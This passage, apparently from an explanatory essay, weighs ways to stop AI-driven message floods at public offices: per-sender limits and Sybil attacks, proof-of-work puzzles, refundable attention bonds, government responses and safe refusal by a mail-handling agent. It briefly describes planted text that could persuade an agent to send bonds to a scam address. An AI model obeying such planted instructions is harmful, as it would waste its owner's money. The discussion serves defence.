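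A limit per sender works only if one person can't pose as many. Suppose the office allows two messages per sender per day, the 70 tenants still write one each, and the clerk reads 80 of the admitted messages at random:

| Identities the attacker uses | Messages admitted | Chance that the clerk reads a given tenant's message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 100% |
| 5 | 80 | 100% |
| 50 | 170 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 2,070 | 4% |

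Assigning lines at random fails in the same way. If there are 100 lines and an attacker uses 100 identities, a tenant has a 63% chance of sharing a line with at least one of those identities. Blocking doesn't help much either, because a blocked sender can open another account, as curl's maintainers found.

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that this is always possible without a central authority to certify identities, except under unrealistic assumptions, such as everyone having equal resources. The housing office can act as that authority for its tenants. It could post a code to each flat and give each code one allowance, so an attacker would have to take over real accounts to get more. Passers-by have no code, so they would still compete with fake strangers.

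Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments use digital identity because it allows automatic limits on each claimant. More than 100 jurisdictions already have such systems, though their quality varies greatly. But an identity check doesn't stop a flood of messages from many real people. If chatbots lead 450 tenants to write about minor problems, none of them has exceeded any reasonable limit.

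### Postage paid in computing time

Another approach is to make senders give up something, such as money or computing time, for every message. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, first presented in 1992, Dwork and Naor (1993) proposed that the sender's computer solve a puzzle for each message. One of them had come back from a short holiday to 241 messages. They chose computation over money because they didn't want a note between friends to cost as much as a stamp.

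The puzzle must be fairly hard to solve but easy to check. For example, solving it might take ten seconds and checking it a hundredth of a second. One kind asks for a square root in modular arithmetic, such as a number whose square leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. The number 6 works, because 36 is 23 plus 13. Checking an answer takes one multiplication, but when the divisor is a 1,024-bit prime, finding the root takes about a thousand multiplications with the best known methods.

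The puzzle depends on the message, the time and the recipient's address, so a sender can't reuse an old solution or solve one puzzle for a million recipients. If each puzzle took ten seconds, one computer could send at most 8,640 messages a day. Dwork and Naor exempted each recipient's frequent correspondents and let approved bulk mailers pay a fee to skip the puzzle.

Laurie and Clayton, in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004), calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be. They estimated that an average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists. Spammers using their own machines could probably charge advertisers up to a tenth of a cent per email, so stopping them would require limiting each machine to 2,000 emails a day, or 43 seconds per puzzle. But spammers also hijack other people's machines, and then they pay nothing for the computing. If they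 controlled a million machines, reducing spam to 1% of legitimate email would require a limit of 250 a day, or 346 seconds per puzzle.

Some honest people send far more than the average of 60, and their computers may be slow, so even limits well above that average would obstruct some of them. Using records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, Laurie and Clayton found that the two limits would stop 0.6% and 1.6% of them from sending their usual day's mail. But many people switch on a computer and send everything at once, while spammers' machines run all night. Counted by the hour, the limits would obstruct 5% and 13% of customers.

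This is a strong case against requiring a puzzle for every email, but a weaker one against Dwork and Naor's design, which exempted frequent correspondents. When a critic objected that only first contacts need a puzzle, Laurie (2004), in *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, accepted that this might well change the calculations but said it would add many complications. CircleID reports that Dwork agreed that hijacked machines had made the idea unusable. It also describes a later proposal to combine puzzles with a sender's reputation, based on the observation that a computer that suddenly starts sending mail is a spammer more than 95% of the time. The housing office's passer-by would be indistinguishable from a spammer by that measure.

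### A bond that honest senders get back

Puzzles and flat charges put the same burden on a sender whether or not the message is worth reading. *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) proposed a charge that depends on the recipient's judgment of the message. The recipient sets a price, and an unknown sender must deposit that amount as an "attention bond", or the message is deleted unread. After reading the message, the recipient either returns the bond or keeps it. Senders the recipient wants to hear from again can then write without a bond.

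A sender's expected cost is the bond multiplied by the chance of losing it. Suppose the office asks for $2, which is what six minutes of the clerk's time costs at $20 an hour:

| Sender | Gain if the clerk reads the message | Chance of losing the bond | Expected cost | Worth sending? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant with a dripping tap | $20 | 2% | 4 cents | Yes |
| Contractor with a relevant offer | $5 | 50% | $1.00 | Yes |
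| Advertiser writing to every office | 10 cents | 95% | $1.90 | No |

A flat charge of $1 would also stop the advertiser, but the tenant would pay $1 instead of an average of 4 cents. The bond works better because senders who know they are likely to waste the clerk's time expect to pay the most.

A bond can sometimes do better than a perfect filter. Suppose a contractor's offer takes $2 of the clerk's time and is worth $1 to the office. A perfect filter would discard it. If the office instead reads the offer and keeps the bond, the office gains $1 and the contractor still gains $3. Loder and colleagues found that this advantage holds only under certain conditions.

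The recipient may also set the bond too high. Suppose senders' gains from a message are spread evenly between zero and $10, and reading the average message costs the recipient $1 more in time than it is worth to them. In Loder and colleagues' model, a recipient who always keeps the bond earns the most by asking for $5.50, which stops 55% of messages. A $1 bond, which stops 10%, gives senders and the recipient the largest combined benefit.

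Loder and colleagues suggest that a recipient might return bonds anyway, both to show that it wants to hear more and to build a reputation for fairness, which attracts good senders who might otherwise write to someone else. These reasons are weak for a housing office, since its tenants can't write to a different landlord. Loder and colleagues also mention giving kept bonds to a charity or the government. That would remove the temptation to keep bonds for the money, but it would leave the office unpaid for its reading time.

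There is little evidence from real senders. Loder and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment in which charging for email made people send fewer messages and choose recipients more carefully. But recipients did not treat the postage as a sign that a message was valuable, and the experiment tested stamps rather than refundable bonds.

John Levine objects in the blog post *Attention Bonds* (2008) that bonds would attract fraud. Criminals could invent banks to issue worthless bonds, or trick people into writing to them and keep the money. A two-dollar bond could also be a large part of a week's spending money for someone in a cybercafe in Ghana or Nepal, who might not have a bank account. Levine adds that bonds need reliable proof of who sent each message, and that such proof would allow more direct ways to deal with spam. Lim argues in *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam* (2008)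 that hijacked computers may make bonds infeasible.

Bonds suit strangers who want to sell something. For an office that already knows its tenants, quotas achieve most of what a bond would, and tenants don't need a bank account to report a gas leak.

### When the sender is an agent

Tedious forms will deter people who fill them in by hand before they deter agents, which don't get bored. In Computer Weekly's *Flood warning* (2026), Tom Loosemore of the consultancy Public Digital describes asking an OpenClaw agent whether his council tax was fair. It reported that his home was in a higher band than all his neighbours' and suggested next steps. He stopped it there, but estimates that it could have researched and filed an appeal with one click, for about 12p. Schmitz and colleagues note that CAPTCHA picture puzzles no longer reliably tell people from machines.

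Computing puzzles are just as weak against an attacker with a specific target. At Laurie and Clayton's figure of about $1 a day to run a machine, a 43-second puzzle costs a twentieth of a cent. Sending the 80 messages needed to fill the clerk's day would then cost 4 cents for the puzzles and 8 cents for the text, at the earlier price for machine-written mail. A small cost might stop spammers because they earn so little per email, but someone trying to bury a complaint may gain hundreds of dollars if it works.

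With a $2 bond on each message, the same 80 messages would cost $160, enough to pay another clerk for eight hours if the office could find one that day. So charging money still deters agents when effort and computing time no longer do. But how much an agent can pay also depends on its owner's wealth, so a wealthy landlord's agent could outbid a tenant's.

A well-designed agent could make charges work more smoothly by estimating its chance of losing a bond, dropping pointless messages, and paying without the login screens that Levine thought too slow. But planted text could draw an agent into the scam Levine described, by persuading it to write to an address that keeps every bond. Owners should therefore cap how much an agent may deposit.

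Agents also need a rule for when nobody replies. Google's programs may try a request up to three times, which could nearly triple the load on a service that is already rejecting most requests. Google also limits retries to 10% of each program's requests, which keeps the increase to about 10%. An agent that emails the housing office every hour until it gets an answer would need a similar limit.

### How governments can respond

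Governments have already reacted to AI-related surges in 56% of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, made applying harder in 14 and redesigned something in 13. The paper also maps what governments could do on a larger scale:

| Response | Example | Speed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees, limits, in-person steps | Japanese authorities blocked comments by internet address | Fast | Deters poor and vulnerable people most |
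| Smaller or narrower benefits | American welfare reforms of the 1990s | Usually needs legislation | Hurts people with valid claims |
| AI processing | Tools in Brazil to detect fake medical certificates | Fast for single steps | Laws often restrict automated decisions |
| Redesigned services | A South Korean service for checking case numbers | Years for large projects | Expensive, and agencies must cooperate |

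Hiring more staff is the obvious addition, but budgets are often tight.

Schmitz and colleagues expect fees and limits to contain most surges, as they did after earlier changes in technology. But they base this on precedent and did not measure whether the recent responses worked. One of their examples, Australia, had only considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests. Fees also don't make letters shorter, may not stop an organised campaign, and are illegal for welfare applications in many places.

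Reducing the mail and speeding up the clerk shorten delays by almost the same amount. When the clerk receives 9.5 messages an hour, cutting the mail by 10% shortens the average time to completion from two hours to 41 minutes, and making the clerk 10% faster shortens it to 40. The two changes differ in how soon they take effect and who bears the burden.

The best argument for suppressing demand is that it works during the emergency, whereas waiting for next year's budget delays every tenant's message, including the urgent ones. A limit can also be narrow. The Netherlands stopped middleman companies from collecting fees on certain kinds of request, but property owners could still object to their tax valuations themselves. New capacity may also attract more mail, as better sorting does in the theory of congestion.

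The argument for more capacity is that many of the extra requests are justified. Suppose a fee stops half of 450 minor complaints but also a tenth of 95 serious ones. The clerk gets 43% fewer complaints, but the office no longer hears about nine or ten serious problems, probably those of its poorest tenants. Loosemore argues that adding friction would start an arms race that both governments and citizens would lose. He wants governments to clarify their rules instead, though he regrets that this would remove useful grey areas.

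Schmitz and colleagues fear that governments will resort to fees and limits because nothing else is ready when a surge comes. They recommend checking now which services are exposed, adding digital identity to those, and finding out which responses are legal. For the housing office, this suggests setting limits per tenant from the start and using the time gained to improve forms and make repair appointments reliable. A fee would be a poor choice because it could deter tenants from reporting gas leaks.

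### How an agent can refuse safely

Amazon and Google have tried several of the following precautions on live services. They have not shown that these work for letters from the public, and the rest is advice:

| Precaution | Basis |
|---|---|
| Tell the sender | Google's practice between programs; advice for email |
| Keep the original | Advice |
| Leave a route for emergencies | Google's practice between programs; advice for a public mailbox |
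| Check a random sample of refused messages | Advice |
| Alert the owner when volume changes | Amazon's practice for rejected requests; advice for email |
| Test the limits with far too much mail | Amazon's practice; advice for email |

Refusing a message has to take little computation. Google warns that a server can become overloaded just by rejecting requests. In the office, an ordinary program should count each sender's messages before the language model reads any of them.

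A tenant who hears nothing may assume that help is coming, so the notice should say that nobody has read the message, when to try again, and which number to call in an emergency. Google's servers can reply "overloaded; don't retry", while Dwork and Naor made notifying the sender optional. However, an attacker who forges 5,000 return addresses could make the agent send 5,000 notices to strangers. Sending at most one notice per address per day would limit the nuisance to any one person, but the office also needs a cap on the total number of notices.

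If the agent keeps the original message, a mistaken refusal only delays it. The text of 5,000 ordinary messages takes up about 10 megabytes, roughly the size of one of the attachments that helped disable the mail server in the trial by Shapira and colleagues. The agent could store text separately so that large photographs can't use up the space it needs.

Google sorts requests into four levels of importance and rejects requests at one level only when it is already rejecting all those at lower levels. This works because Google's own engineers set the levels. Tenants and attackers would set the importance of their own messages, so the office also needs an emergency telephone line that a flood of messages can't block.

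A random sample of refused messages shows whether the limits are blocking the wrong ones, but it recovers few of them. Suppose the agent refuses 5,000 messages, of which ten are urgent. A clerk who reads 50 at random has about a 10% chance of finding an urgent one. If none of the 50 is urgent, up to 6% of the rest, or nearly 300 messages, could still be urgent. Ten days of such samples without an urgent message would lower that figure to about 0.6%, if the mail stayed similar.

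Amazon records which clients its servers reject and what those clients requested, and raises an alarm when rejections become significant. Yanacek also warns against including rejected requests in measurements of speed. If the agent instantly refused 60% of the mail, its median response time would be near zero even if every accepted message waited two days. The office should track that wait separately, along with the number and length of messages and how many it refuses. An alert about any of these should reach the owner by telephone or text, because an email would land in the flooded mailbox.
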